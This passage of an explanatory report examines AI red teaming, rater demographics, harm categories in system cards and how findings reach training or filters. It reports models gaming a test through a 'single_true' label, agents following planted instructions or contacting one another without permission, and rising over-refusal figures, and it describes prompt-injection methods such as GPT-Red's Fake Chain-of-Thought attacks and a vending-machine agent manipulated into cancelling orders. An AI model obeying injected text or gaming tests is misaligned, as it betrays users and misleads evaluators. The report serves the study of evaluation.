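They then test whether the result could be due to chance. They keep each rater's answers but shuffle the demographic profiles, so a white man's answers might be paired with a Latina's profile. They recalculate the scores for these made-up groups and repeat the process many times. If the made-up groups rarely have scores as extreme as the real group's, the real grouping probably matters.

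Prabhakaran and colleagues applied this to the 104 DICES raters. Neither age nor gender had a significant effect alone, but some combinations of ethnicity and gender did:

| Group | Raters | C_I | C_X | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latino women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| All Latino raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
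| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

The index shows that a group shares a view, but not what that view is. The ratings do show this for white men, who chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". A panel of white men would probably have rated more conversations safe than the full pool did.

The C_I and C_X columns are more useful than the index for judging how much groups differ. All the cohesion scores are much closer to 0 than to 1. Even white men, the group with the highest index, agreed with one another only a little more than they would by chance. A developer who hired five Asian women to learn how Asian women see a conversation would probably get several conflicting answers.

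The same method gave different results on D3, a dataset in which 4,309 raters from 21 countries judged whether social media comments were offensive. Region mattered, with an index of 1.361 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.307 for North America, while the indices for the Indian and Chinese cultural regions were close to 1. Age mattered too, unlike in DICES. So the demographic traits that matter for one kind of content may not matter for another. Agreement within each region was again low, with every score below 0.15.

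### From individual ratings to a panel's verdict

Developers often combine several ratings into one label by majority vote, and this can enlarge a difference between groups. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would call a certain reply unsafe. A developer picks five raters at random from one group and goes with the majority. If p is the share of the group that would say "unsafe", the chance that at least three of the five say so is:

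10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This comes to 0.68 for group A and 0.32 for group B, so a gap of 20 percentage points between individuals becomes a gap of about 36 points between panels.

STAR found a smaller gap for hate speech, with members of the targeted group rating replies unsafe 50% of the time and outsiders 41%. At those rates, a majority of five raters would call the reply unsafe with probability 0.50 if all five were members of the group and 0.33 if all were outsiders. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, which give probabilities of 0.39 and 0.33.

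A developer who wants a more diverse panel may replace just one person. If one member of the targeted group joins four outsiders, the chance of an "unsafe" verdict on the hate speech example rises only from 0.33 to 0.37.

Hiring more raters from the same group doesn't remove the difference. With 101 raters on each panel, the members' panel would still say "unsafe" half the time, and the outsiders' panel only about 3% of the time. In a larger panel, the result depends less on who happened to be picked and more on the group's own leaning.

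The voting rule can matter more than the raters' group. If the developer treats a reply as unsafe when even one of five raters objects, five outsiders would flag the reply with probability 0.93, up from 0.33 under majority vote, and five members would flag it with probability 0.97. In this example, a reader of a system card would learn more from the voting rule than from the raters' ethnicity.

These calculations assume that raters judge independently and that every reply divides the groups equally. STAR reports only averages, so the two groups might instead agree completely on 91 replies out of 100 and disagree completely on the other nine. The average gap would still be nine points, but the panels' verdicts would differ only on those nine replies, however many raters the developer hired. The real pattern probably lies between these two cases. The calculations also don't show whether a changed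 label would change a model. Researchers have studied that separately by training models on different groups' ratings.

Differences between groups can be small compared with the differences inside them. If 50% of members and 41% of outsiders consider a reply unsafe, two randomly chosen members will disagree about it 50% of the time, two outsiders 48% of the time, and a member and an outsider 50% of the time. Comparing pairs of raters would barely reveal the groups, even though large panels from each would often reach opposite verdicts. In DICES, too, raters disagreed with members of their own groups nearly as much as with everyone else.

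Replacing one rater with another therefore changes a label mainly because individuals differ, and only slightly because groups differ. Group differences matter more when a whole rating workforce is replaced, because individual differences tend to cancel out and the group's leaning remains.

### How the task changes the judgment

Raters' answers also depend on what the developer asks them. For *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues recruited 637 people of varied age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 prompts and images from Adversarial Nibbler, with each person seeing about 50. Raters scored every image from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought other people would find it.

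Women rated harm to themselves at 0.98 on average and men at 0.77, a gap of 0.21. When the question was about harm to other people, the averages were 1.21 and 1.13, a gap of 0.08. The gap between Black and white raters fell from 0.39 to 0.19. A developer could therefore cut an apparent difference between groups by half or more by changing a few words of the question. This evidence is fairly strong because the same people answered both versions.

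After Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, the difference between men and women in how they scored themselves and others was almost the same. The many images that sexualised women therefore probably don't explain why women gave higher scores. A similar check on race and nationality also changed little. Some raters may be more sensitive to harm in general. If so, part of STAR's gap could reflect which people happened to rate as members and which as outsiders, rather than any special insight into their own group.

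Members of a targeted group aren't always the stricter judges, either. One prompt contained a racial slur against Black people. All the Black raters who saw the resulting image called it safe, and everyone else called it unsafe. With about 32 raters per image, only a handful would have been Black, so this is just an anecdote.

The raters also left 5,372 comments, many of them about things the form didn't ask about, which a developer who kept only the ticked boxes would have missed. The form offered categories such as bias, sexual content and violence, but people also wrote that distorted faces disturbed them, or that a prompt was harmful even though the image wasn't. They mentioned fear 233 times, often about images they hadn't marked as harmful.

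Wang and colleagues conclude that guidelines influence which images raters flag and how they justify their choices. This is plausible, and the raters' comments show that the form left out some of their concerns. However, all the raters used the same guidelines, so the study can't show how much different guidelines would have changed the labels. The comments also overrepresent some raters, since a third wrote none and 14% wrote more than 20 each.

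Clear rules can't remove all disagreement. STAR's raters judged one specified rule at a time, and their agreement was 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, far higher than in DICES. Some of their remaining disagreements were about the rule's wording, such as whether a fictional story containing a stereotype "promotes" it. When two raters were far apart, STAR sent their written reasons to a third, who usually weighed both sides before deciding. A developer using this procedure might get a different label from one who counted votes, even with the same raters.

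### Where the samples are too small

The most striking results in GRASP, the highest and lowest indices in the table, come from groups of only nine people. Of the six indices, only white men's remained significant after a correction for running many tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues considered some combinations of age and ethnicity too small to assess, and a few contained just two raters. STAR had trouble recruiting enough non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, so it provides less evidence about attacks on those groups.

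It is even harder to tell whether members of a group and outsiders differ about a single reply. If the true rates of objection are 50% and 41%, a researcher would need about 480 raters from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. DICES had at most 25 people in any ethnic group, and most studies have far fewer raters per item. Such studies can detect a group's leaning across hundreds of conversations, but they can't settle whether the group objects to a particular one.

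The number of places attackers come from matters as well as the number of attackers. PLACES had hundreds of participants but only one university in each region, and all its attackers were students. They were probably younger, better educated and more familiar with Western media than their neighbours, so a fishmonger in Cape Coast, for example, might have found problems that no student there noticed.

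A better experiment would give university students in Kano and Ohio the same workshops, pay and instructions, and have both groups attack the same model. Raters from both places would then judge all the attacks without knowing who wrote them. This would separate differences in what the attackers found from differences in what the raters considered harmful. Repeating the experiment at a second pair of universities would show whether any difference came from the countries or the particular universities.

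## Listing the harm categories and the gaps

Red teamers usually work from a list of harms, often written by someone else. The differences between teams described above matter mainly for harms the list covers. The list is also one of the easier parts of the process for an outsider to study, because developers report many of their results by category. Working out what the categories mean takes longer than the afternoon needed to copy them from a system card.

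### How to code a system card

It's best to give every test its own row, even when two tests share a category name, and to record seven things about each:

1. the name of the category
2. the developer's definition, or the nearest thing to one
3. the number of prompts, questions or conversations
4. the languages
5. whether the test measures capability, willingness or over-refusal
6. whether the developer left its outside safeguards switched on
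7. whether it published a result

Capability is what a model can do, such as working out why a virus experiment failed, and willingness is whether it does so when asked. Only willingness and over-refusal bear directly on a model's values.

Each test needs its own row because developers use the same name for different tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models it updated in August, has four scores for self-harm. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an acceptable response 93.4% of the time on difficult prompts taken from real use, 98.7% on the tests for teenagers and 92.3% when the request included an image. In long conversations with simulated users, 90.1% of its replies were acceptable. The four tests use different material, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but recording only "self-harm: tested" would lose most of the information.

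### The GPT-6 Astra card

The table applies this method to some of the main tests in OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra. "Not stated" means OpenAI's description of the test omits the detail.

| Test | Harm categories | Number of items | Measures | Outside safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts from real use | Eight in August, including hate and self-harm | Not stated | Willingness | Off |
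| Users under 18 | Six | Not stated | Willingness | Teen protections on |
| Long simulated conversations | Mental health, emotional reliance, self-harm | Not stated | Willingness | Not stated |
| Fixed jailbreaks | Biology, violence, cybersecurity | Not stated | Willingness under attack | Off |
| Virology troubleshooting | Biological weapons | 322 questions | Capability | Not stated |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | Biological weapons | 60 questions | Capability | Not stated |

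OpenAI published results for all six. It doesn't specify the language of the prompts in its descriptions, a serious omission for a product used worldwide.

OpenAI calls the first group its Production Benchmarks. In August they had eight categories: violent illicit behaviour, nonviolent illicit behaviour, extremism, hate, self-harm, gore, sexual content, and sexual content involving minors. OpenAI used the benchmarks again for Astra four weeks later, though it warns that its policies, datasets and graders change over time.

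The August scores give a rough minimum size for two of these tests. On extremism, each of the six model versions in the table scored 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906. If every conversation counts once and either passes or fails, the smallest test that could produce all three scores has 53 conversations, with three, four and five failures respectively. The same reasoning gives at least 57 conversations for hate. The real tests may be several times larger. But if the extremism test did have 53 conversations, Sol's score of 0.906 would be compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.96, and a two-point change would be weak evidence of a real difference.

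OpenAI defines the six categories for users under 18 more fully than most. It trained Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers, encourage age-restricted challenges or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Sol's weakest teen category in August was eating disorders, at 0.808, and OpenAI reports that Astra improved most in this category and in age-restricted goods and activities. OpenAI ran these tests with its teen protections in place, which include filters as well as training, so the filters may partly account for a good score.

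The eight general categories in August didn't include eating disorders. An adult's request for ways to hide weight loss, like the woman's in the earlier example, might come under self-harm, mental health, or no category. The teen score can't substitute for an adult score, because OpenAI applies stricter thresholds to teenagers in this area.

OpenAI scores its simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm reply by reply, which makes failures look rarer than if it counted whole conversations. Sol scored 90.1% on self-harm. If its failures were independent, only about 35% of ten-reply conversations would be free of them (0.901¹⁰). Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the true figure is likely higher, but it can't be calculated from the published score. Astra improved on Sol in all three categories.

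The laboratory questions show why it's worth separating capability from willingness. Astra answered 63.33% of the 60 questions correctly. To get an upper bound on what the model knows, OpenAI then counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as a success, which added 16 questions and raised the score to 90%. The lower score may understate the model's knowledge because it counts those 16 responses as failures.

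Over-refusal also needs its own rows. OpenAI's chart shows Astra handling harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while being more helpful with legitimate ones. In biology, however, refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1.1% for Sol to 2.2% for Astra. In SecureBio's outside test, Astra also allowed fewer harmless requests than Sol, 95.3% compared with 99%. The increase in refusals is small and perhaps worth it, but the overall chart doesn't show it.

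### The Claude Opus 5 card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, six weeks before Astra, and organises its card differently. One group of tests covers its Usage Policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models. These tests use single harmful requests, single harmless requests and longer conversations. Child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias, social bias and election integrity have separate sections. Other tests cover malicious use of Claude as an agent, including online influence campaigns.

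Anthropic therefore reports on both willingness and over-refusal. It found that Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The influence-campaign test also separates capability from willingness. A version without refusal training was far from able to run a campaign by itself, while the fully trained version refused the tasks. Testing only the finished model would not have shown whether it had a dangerous ability it was refusing to use.

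The two cards also treat safeguards differently. OpenAI runs its main content tests without system-level safeguards, to see how the model itself behaves. Anthropic by default tests the final version with safeguards included, in contrast to the helpful-only version, which has none. "Safeguards" here seems to include refusal training, so a reader has to check for each test whether classifiers were also running. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, also affects the results. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than when developers accessed it directly without a system prompt.

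Some of what Anthropic noticed doesn't fit any harm category. For example, a passing result for self-harm wouldn't show that Opus 5's answers were often longer and more detailed than is desirable in harm-reduction contexts, where someone who is going to do something risky anyway wants to do it more safely.

### Comparing company lists with public ones

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks in 16 company policies and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China into a single scheme. The scheme has 314 categories under four broad headings: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. A follow-up benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024, has 5,694 prompts based on the scheme, or about 18 per category.

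The companies have since rewritten their rules, so the scheme is mainly of historical interest as a record of policy, but it's still a useful vocabulary. It also shows why counting categories is pointless, since a list of 314 may cover no more than a list of 12 with broader headings. And a policy that forbids something doesn't establish that anyone tested for it.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, uses a list of 12 in its AILuminate safety test:

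- violent crimes
- nonviolent crimes
- sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons
- suicide and self-harm
- hate
- privacy
- defamation
- intellectual property
- sexual content
- specialised advice, which covers elections, money, health and law

China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the country's official list in 2024, in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting separatism or damaging the country's image. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial violations, seven the rights of other people, and two the accuracy and reliability of the service in sensitive uses.

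The Chinese document is unusually specific about testing. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The first group of risks fits with the political refusals Chinese models are known for. But the questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a model that refused every question about politics should fail.

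The next table compares the four lists. A dash means no heading in the list names or clearly includes the harm. For the two models, a general test may still cover it.

| Harm | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | MLCommons | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under harm to health |
| Eating disorders | Teenagers | Yes | Under self-harm | – |
| Emotional reliance | Yes | – | – | – |
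| Hate or discrimination | Yes | Social bias | Yes | Yes, nine risks |
| Political even-handedness | – | Yes | – | – |
| Elections | – | Yes | Under specialised advice | – |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Defamation | – | – | Yes | Under reputation |
| Intellectual property | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Threats to state unity | – | – | – | Yes |

Some of these differences probably only reflect how each list groups harms. Anthropic's Usage Policy tests may well include hateful requests, and MLCommons puts eating disorders under self-harm. Others look like real differences in priority. Only the Chinese list treats separatism as a separate risk, and only OpenAI has a heading for emotional reliance, which makes sense for a company with a very large consumer chatbot. A reader could reasonably guess that OpenAI has worked harder than the average developer on users who become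 too attached to its model, but not that its model behaves differently from Anthropic's, since Anthropic could have produced the same behaviour another way.

### How categories get onto the list

OpenAI's recent cards contain examples of three of the criteria that it gave NIST: expected uses, new capabilities and past policy problems.

OpenAI based its tests for "dots", the always-on agents it launched in late September, on how it expected people to use them. A dot may work for days while circumstances change, so OpenAI tested what happens when someone withdraws permission or changes the scope halfway through a task. A chatbot that only answers questions would not need this test. The dots behaved properly in 45 of 49 trials.

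OpenAI added three biology tests for Astra to detect whether a model could help experts design new pathogens, which wasn't a realistic worry with earlier, less capable chatbots. The tests use unpublished laboratory data, and one covers how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. The list is therefore most detailed where older models failed, and a harm that they happened to handle well may get less attention when a new model handles it worse.

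The stated criteria work less well for elections. They would have led a reader to expect a section on elections in OpenAI's Astra card, but its contents include none. In 2024, OpenAI gave elections as its example of political context, and it released the model two months before the US midterms. Anthropic introduced a new election test in July. OpenAI may have tested for election harms without reporting it.

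An incident can quickly create a new harm category. While working on difficult ExploitGym problems, earlier OpenAI models were involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built the planted-target test described earlier and began measuring whether agents contact one another without permission, which probably wouldn't have appeared on a harm list from 2023. In one such test, an agent with a browsing task could find a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did.

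Categories also come from law. Anthropic's compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice sets out how the company assesses the main categories of systemic risk. Chinese providers take many of their categories from the official list.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed earlier work and argue that red teaming tends to favour risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have caused a public controversy. Harms such as misgendering and the erasure of a culture seldom make it into formal tests. They found another reason for such gaps in their 22 interviews. Practitioners often adapt existing datasets instead of starting from scratch, so a category that someone left out years ago can stay out because nobody revisits the decision. They also found that practitioners neglect the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user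 is when they think about risk.

This account fits the two companies only in part. OpenAI measures emotional reliance even though it is hard to measure, but emotional reliance has also been a public controversy. The practitioners in the study worked on red-teaming datasets in general, so their habits may differ from those of the people who write OpenAI's or Anthropic's lists. The 2025 study by Singh and colleagues suggests that timing is a further obstacle. Most of their interviewees preferred red teaming to happen just before release, which would leave little time to build a proper test for a newly identified harm.

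### What a missing category can mean

When a harm isn't on a list, there are at least five possible explanations.

**Nobody thought of it.** People tend to assume this explanation for a gap, and it's sometimes right, as when OpenAI missed sycophancy before releasing a GPT-4o update in 2025. It's nearly impossible to confirm from a system card, but a reader can sometimes rule it out, because someone at the developer must have thought of any harm that appears in its usage policy or behaviour specification.

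**The developer tested for it and didn't publish the result.** OpenAI states that its internal report on Astra's safeguards contains details "not suitable for public disclosure", such as information that would help attackers. So unpublished results exist, but an outsider can't tell which missing categories they cover. Later cards are limited evidence of earlier testing. In August, OpenAI published its teen tests for the first time and included scores for several older models, but it might have had those scores for months or run a new test on the old models that week.

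**The developer retired the test.** This is the easiest explanation to confirm, because OpenAI usually announces the change and old cards remain available. In August, Sol scored 1.000 on a test of malicious instructions hidden in connected apps. In September, OpenAI dropped the test because recent models scored too close to the maximum for it to be informative. OpenAI had replaced its older content tests with the Production Benchmarks for the same reason. A near-perfect score on an old test is slightly encouraging about the model, but it may only mean that the test had become too easy.

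Developers retire tests for other reasons too. OpenAI is dropping a protein-binding test on which Astra scored zero. The model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target without being told how many there were, but a label in the test's software contained the words "single_true", and some earlier versions of the model used this to infer that there was only one.

**The developer left the harm to a safeguard.** In August, Sol scored 0.914 on sexual content, significantly worse than the 0.970 of the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway and pointed to a separate system that keeps graphic erotic material from users. With Astra, monitors outside the model block some biology help that the model isn't trained to refuse, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Unless the developer describes its filters in enough detail, a reader can't tell whether a filter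 or the model's training prevented the harm.

**The developer relied on tests of another model.** OpenAI didn't run its tests for the most dangerous biological capabilities on GPT-6 Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier tests. Anthropic may likewise skip its most laborious investigations for models that don't advance the frontier. This is sensible for capabilities, since a weaker model is unlikely to have a dangerous skill that a stronger one lacks, but it would be a poor argument about values, because a weaker model can easily be more willing to do harm.

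Comparing several cards from the same developer helps a little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, adds a section called MentalHealthBench but lacks the Astra card's section on harmful requests to agents. That section returned on 26 October in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, so its absence did not show that OpenAI had lost interest in the subject. The cards cover different models, and the choice of tests may depend on the product. A gap would suggest a lasting decision only if it appeared in several successive cards for similar models. The Astra list is already out of date in this respect, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

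An outsider can often recognise a retired test, a reliance on another model or a declared safeguard. But a harm the developer never considered usually looks the same as one it tested for without publishing the test. In the first case the developer has probably done nothing specific about the harm, while in the second it may have spent months on it.

### Why a category doesn't show where the line is

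A category on the list is decent evidence that the developer paid attention to a harm, but much weaker evidence of what the developer decided about it. Suppose two companies both list sexual content and both report a score of 98%. One forbids all erotica, and the other allows it for adults and forbids only material involving coercion. Their models would treat a romance novelist very differently, yet their system cards would look the same. The score measures agreement with the company's own policy, so readers can infer little from it about the model's behaviour unless they know the policy.

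In OpenAI's own biology tests, for example, Astra without its full set of safeguards responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests and 97.0% of those with both peaceful and harmful uses. By SecureBio's standard, described earlier, a version with safeguards scored only 82.9%. The comparison isn't exact because the two used different prompts and scoring. But extra safeguards should have raised the refusal rate, so much of the gap probably comes from disagreement about which requests are dangerous.

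A company can also change what a model may do within a harm category without renaming the category. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same cybersecurity safeguards as Claude Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users, because attackers more often need to do that. A harm list would include "cybersecurity" for both models, but a programmer who asked each to check source code for security holes could get help from Opus 5 and be blocked by Fable 5.

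The definition, the second item on the coding sheet, is therefore the one most worth looking for outside the system card. Usage policies and behaviour specifications often contain it, and sample prompts with the developer's verdicts are even more useful. If none of these is available, it's safer to write "attention, line unknown" than to fill in the reader's own idea of what counts as hate or dangerous advice.

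## Tracing the findings into training, filters or neither

A developer can list a harm, hire good testers and collect hundreds of failures, then still release a model with the same values it had before testing. The effect of those failures depends on whether the developer uses them in training, in filters or not at all.

In the earlier example, a woman who had recovered from an eating disorder got a model to explain, in coded terms, how to hide weight loss. The developer could do at least eight things with her transcript:

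| What the developer does | Does the model change? | Does the product change? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds her choice between two replies to the preference data | Yes, after training | Yes |
| Writes a rule about coded diet talk for an automated grader | Only if the grader scores replies during training | Only if the model does |
| Has an attacking model write thousands of similar requests and trains on them | Yes | Yes |
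| Teaches a classifier to catch the coded terms | No | Yes |
| Adds a warning to the system prompt | No | Yes, in apps that use the prompt |
| Changes its usage policy | No | Only if someone enforces it |
| Turns her request into a test for later models | No | No |
| Nothing | No | No |

An automated grader scores replies by written rules, like the judges described earlier. A new rule can change the model's values if the developer uses the scores in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the grader only scores finished models, the rule changes only the published score. OpenAI briefly mentions grading during reinforcement learning as one source of GPT-6 Astra's better alignment, without linking that grading to any particular testers.

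OpenAI told NIST that it turns some findings into tests for later models. Ahmad and colleagues list risk assessments as another use. Neither use changes the model that the woman attacked. Her finding can even stop counting as a failure if the developer changes its policy to allow adults this kind of advice.

Developers often call several of these measures "mitigations". When OpenAI reported that it had put mitigations in place against the new jailbreaks of Astra, for example, readers couldn't tell from that word alone whether the company had retrained the model or adjusted a filter. A reader interested in the model's values is safest counting only the measures that the developer says it trained into the model, and marking the others as unknown.

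Some measures involve both the model and the product. OpenAI added new rules about teenagers to Astra's post-training. A separate system estimates whether a user is under 18, and Astra is trained to behave differently if so. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users its systems have flagged as high-risk. Astra therefore has more than one set of refusals, and an adult tester who hasn't been flagged would see only one of them.

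### Fable 5's rerouted requests

Claude Fable 5 is an example of how much a developer can change without retraining a model. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). At launch, when a classifier triggered in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app told the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

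That figure understates how much the classifiers matter to someone studying Fable 5's values. Most people use a chatbot for ordinary work, but someone checking how it handles dangerous biology would ask about little else. Nearly all of that person's questions could go to Opus 4.8, and the answers would then reveal Opus 4.8's values.

The same classifier can also make Fable 5 appear to have two different values. When it flags a request sent through the programming interface (API), the system by default blocks the request and returns a reason instead of falling back to another model. A student who asks about a toxin in the app may therefore get a helpful answer from Opus 4.8, while a developer who sends the same question through the API gets a refusal, and neither result shows what Fable 5 would have written.

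In August, two months after the launch, Anthropic made the biology classifier much narrower. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's rules and asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback. They made new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests and research with both good and bad uses. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Someone who asked the app to explain a blood test might have got an answer from Opus 4.8 in June and from Fable 5 in August, even though Anthropic had retrained only the classifier.

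The virologists who advised on Fable 5's biology safeguards clearly affected where the filter draws its line, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model absorbed their caution. Similarly, in an outside bug bounty that Anthropic ran before launch, people spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, and found none. This is good evidence that the classifiers were hard to get past, but weak evidence about how Fable 5 behaves without them.

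Some findings made after release can't easily reach training. Anthropic keeps business customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to detect new attacks and reduce false alarms, and it has promised not to train new Claude models on this data. An attack found in this traffic could help improve a classifier, but under this policy the transcript itself couldn't be used to train a new Claude model.

Public criticism can change the product even faster than testing does. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research and reversed the policy after a backlash that began within hours of the launch. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the system card to describe a safeguard that sends these AI research requests to an Opus model. The app now notifies users when this happens. The reversal doesn't show that Fable 5 itself became more willing to help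 AI researchers.

Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September.

### Repairs in the system prompt

One finding from Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 on suicide and self-harm led mostly to changes in the product. The company's policy experts noticed that the model increasingly suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker. Clinicians disagree about this advice, and research hasn't shown that it reduces the urge to self-harm. The model also offered diagnoses that users hadn't mentioned and sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope.

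Before the release, Anthropic added instructions about these behaviours to the system prompt on its website. Fable 5 responded appropriately in 58% of long conversations about self-harm without a system prompt and in 96% with the website's prompt (Anthropic, 2026). The margins of error were 14 and 6 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The 58% was also below the 70% for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, but that difference is within the margins of error. The prompt also slightly raised refusals of harmless requests, from 0% to 0.45%.

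The 96% is the right figure for someone deciding whether to use Anthropic's website, but the 58% is more informative about the model's values. A company that built a counselling app on Fable 5 without adding its own instructions would get a result closer to the 58%, which is why Anthropic encourages developers to add similar safeguards.

One small example is the closed helpline of NEDA, an American eating disorder charity. Somebody found the model recommending it, and Anthropic's system prompt now directs users of its website to another organisation. The model still has the outdated information, so it may recommend the closed line without the prompt.

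The prompt made the model less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm or offer diagnoses, but had less effect on its tendency to agree that self-harm works as a way of coping. Anthropic says it is working to address these problems in training for future releases. If it does, the experts who tested Fable 5 will have influenced a later model's values more than those of the model they tested. That influence should show in the next model's scores without a system prompt.

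### Adversarial training with GPT-Red

In adversarial training, a developer generates attacks on a model and trains it to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company has done this for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. For example, a web page might contain a line telling the agent to send the user's private files to a stranger.

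GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which OpenAI trained it at the same time as a varied group of defending models:

1. OpenAI set up a realistic scenario and specified which part GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email, and what would count as success.
2. GPT-Red wrote an injection, saw how the defender responded and tried again.
3. OpenAI's training process rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks, and rewarded the defenders for resisting them and finishing the user's task.
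4. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. It had used earlier versions the same way for each production model since GPT-5.3.

This account is unusual because it follows one kind of attack from discovery to result. An early version of GPT-Red found what OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, in which the injected text imitates the model's private reasoning. They succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI changed other things between those models, so training on GPT-Red's attacks may not explain the whole drop, but it very probably explains much of it. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes as the user and tries to override the developer's instructions.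 On indirect injections, which are hidden in emails or web pages, the defender's success rate later rose from 96.23% with Sol to 99.79% with Astra.

A model could get such scores by refusing to do anything with emails or web pages. OpenAI tested for this and reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected.

As with other automated red teaming, the choice of scenarios probably matters much more here than who the human red teamers were. When both attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and human red teamers in 13%. OpenAI also says that human exercises can't supply enough varied attacks to make a model robust through training. OpenAI trained the model to follow its user and developer rather than a stranger's text when it acts as an agent. That value is quite narrow, and learning it wouldn't teach the model what to say to someone with an eating disorder.

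Even GPT-Red's findings don't all go into training. OpenAI let it attack an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still being tested as of its July post.

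### Anthropic's 2022 red team

Anthropic's early work contains a rare public account of how human red teamers' judgments reached a model. Current methods are quite different, but newer system cards seldom describe the steps in this much detail.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all from Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. They received instructions to "make the AI behave badly" and a short list of example topics, but no definition of "harmful". Most conversations lasted between one and four turns. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, so each choice reflected one person's opinion.

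Anthropic trained a preference model on the choices from attacks on one of its models, which had received 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks. It then used the preference model in two ways:

- **Filtering.** The system wrote 16 replies, and the preference model picked the two least harmful for the worker to see. This is called rejection sampling. The model that wrote the replies didn't change.
- **Training.** Anthropic used reinforcement learning to adjust the model until it wrote replies that scored well.

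The same workers' judgments therefore changed the model itself under one method but only the product under the other. For the largest models, with 52 billion parameters, the two methods had about the same average harmlessness score. Someone who saw only the replies would have had trouble telling which system had new values.

The scores are limited as evidence because they came from the same preference model that Anthropic had used for filtering and training. The workers' ratings of their own success are more independent. By those ratings, the filtered system was the hardest to attack, partly because it tended to be evasive. According to the preference model's scores, the models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

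### Who the workers were

Of the 324 workers, 115 filled in a demographic survey. White people made up 82% of the respondents, and about two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. Ten respondents were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. These demographics alone aren't enough to conclude that Anthropic gave its model the values of educated white Americans.

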